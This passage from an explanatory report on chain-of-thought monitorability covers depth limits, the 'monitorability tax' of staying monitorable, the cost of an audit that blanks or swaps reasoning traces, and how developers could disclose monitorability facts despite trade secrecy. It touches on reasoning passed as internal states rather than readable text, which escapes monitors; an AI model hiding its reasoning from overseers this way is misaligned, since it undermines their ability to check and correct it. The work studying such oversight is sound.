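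Geoffrey Irving, who has consulted experts on circuit complexity, argues that a limit on depth has to be very low to rule out much, and calls a limit in the hundreds "a fake bound". Even an accurate depth figure for Astra would describe only one model, not how several copies exchange information in OpenAI's multi-agent products or which component writes the final answer.

### Cost and trade secrets

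Developers could object that monitorable designs are less efficient. Kahn cites studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90 percent less computing power. Passing internal states between agents can also be faster than writing text. In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo call the net disadvantage of staying monitorable the "monitorability tax". If it is large, a company that accepts it alone may lose to competitors that don't, even when all of them would be better off accepting it. They suggest that voluntary agreements, laws or international agreements could solve this, depending on the size of the tax, and that governments should prepare ways to verify compliance.

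The audit takes far fewer resources than changing an architecture. It requires five extra runs of the reader per case, or 5,000 for the bank's 1,000 cases: one with the trace blanked, one with the trace swapped, one with the question withheld, one with both the trace and the question withheld, and one repeating the original run. Rejected traces also need little storage. Eight traces of 10,000 tokens each take up roughly 320 kilobytes as plain text, so a million applications would need about 320 gigabytes. Protecting the applicants' personal information in those traces may well cost more than storing them.

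Trade secrecy is a stronger objection. A company's architecture may be one of its main advantages, and competitors can train their own models on its reasoning traces. Redwood Research accepts that its proposal would reveal some intellectual property, but considers the public interest more important. It also suggests ways to reveal less. An outside evaluator could verify a company's figures by interviewing employees, who could report false statements to the evaluator in confidence. The company could publish depth as a multiple of an open model's depth, and redact sensitive details from other reports.

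Some of the most useful facts about a split system are also among the least sensitive. A developer could state whether the reader receives the question, whether the reasoning model passes only text to the reader, and how often blanking the trace changes the decision. None of this requires publishing any traces or describing how either model works.
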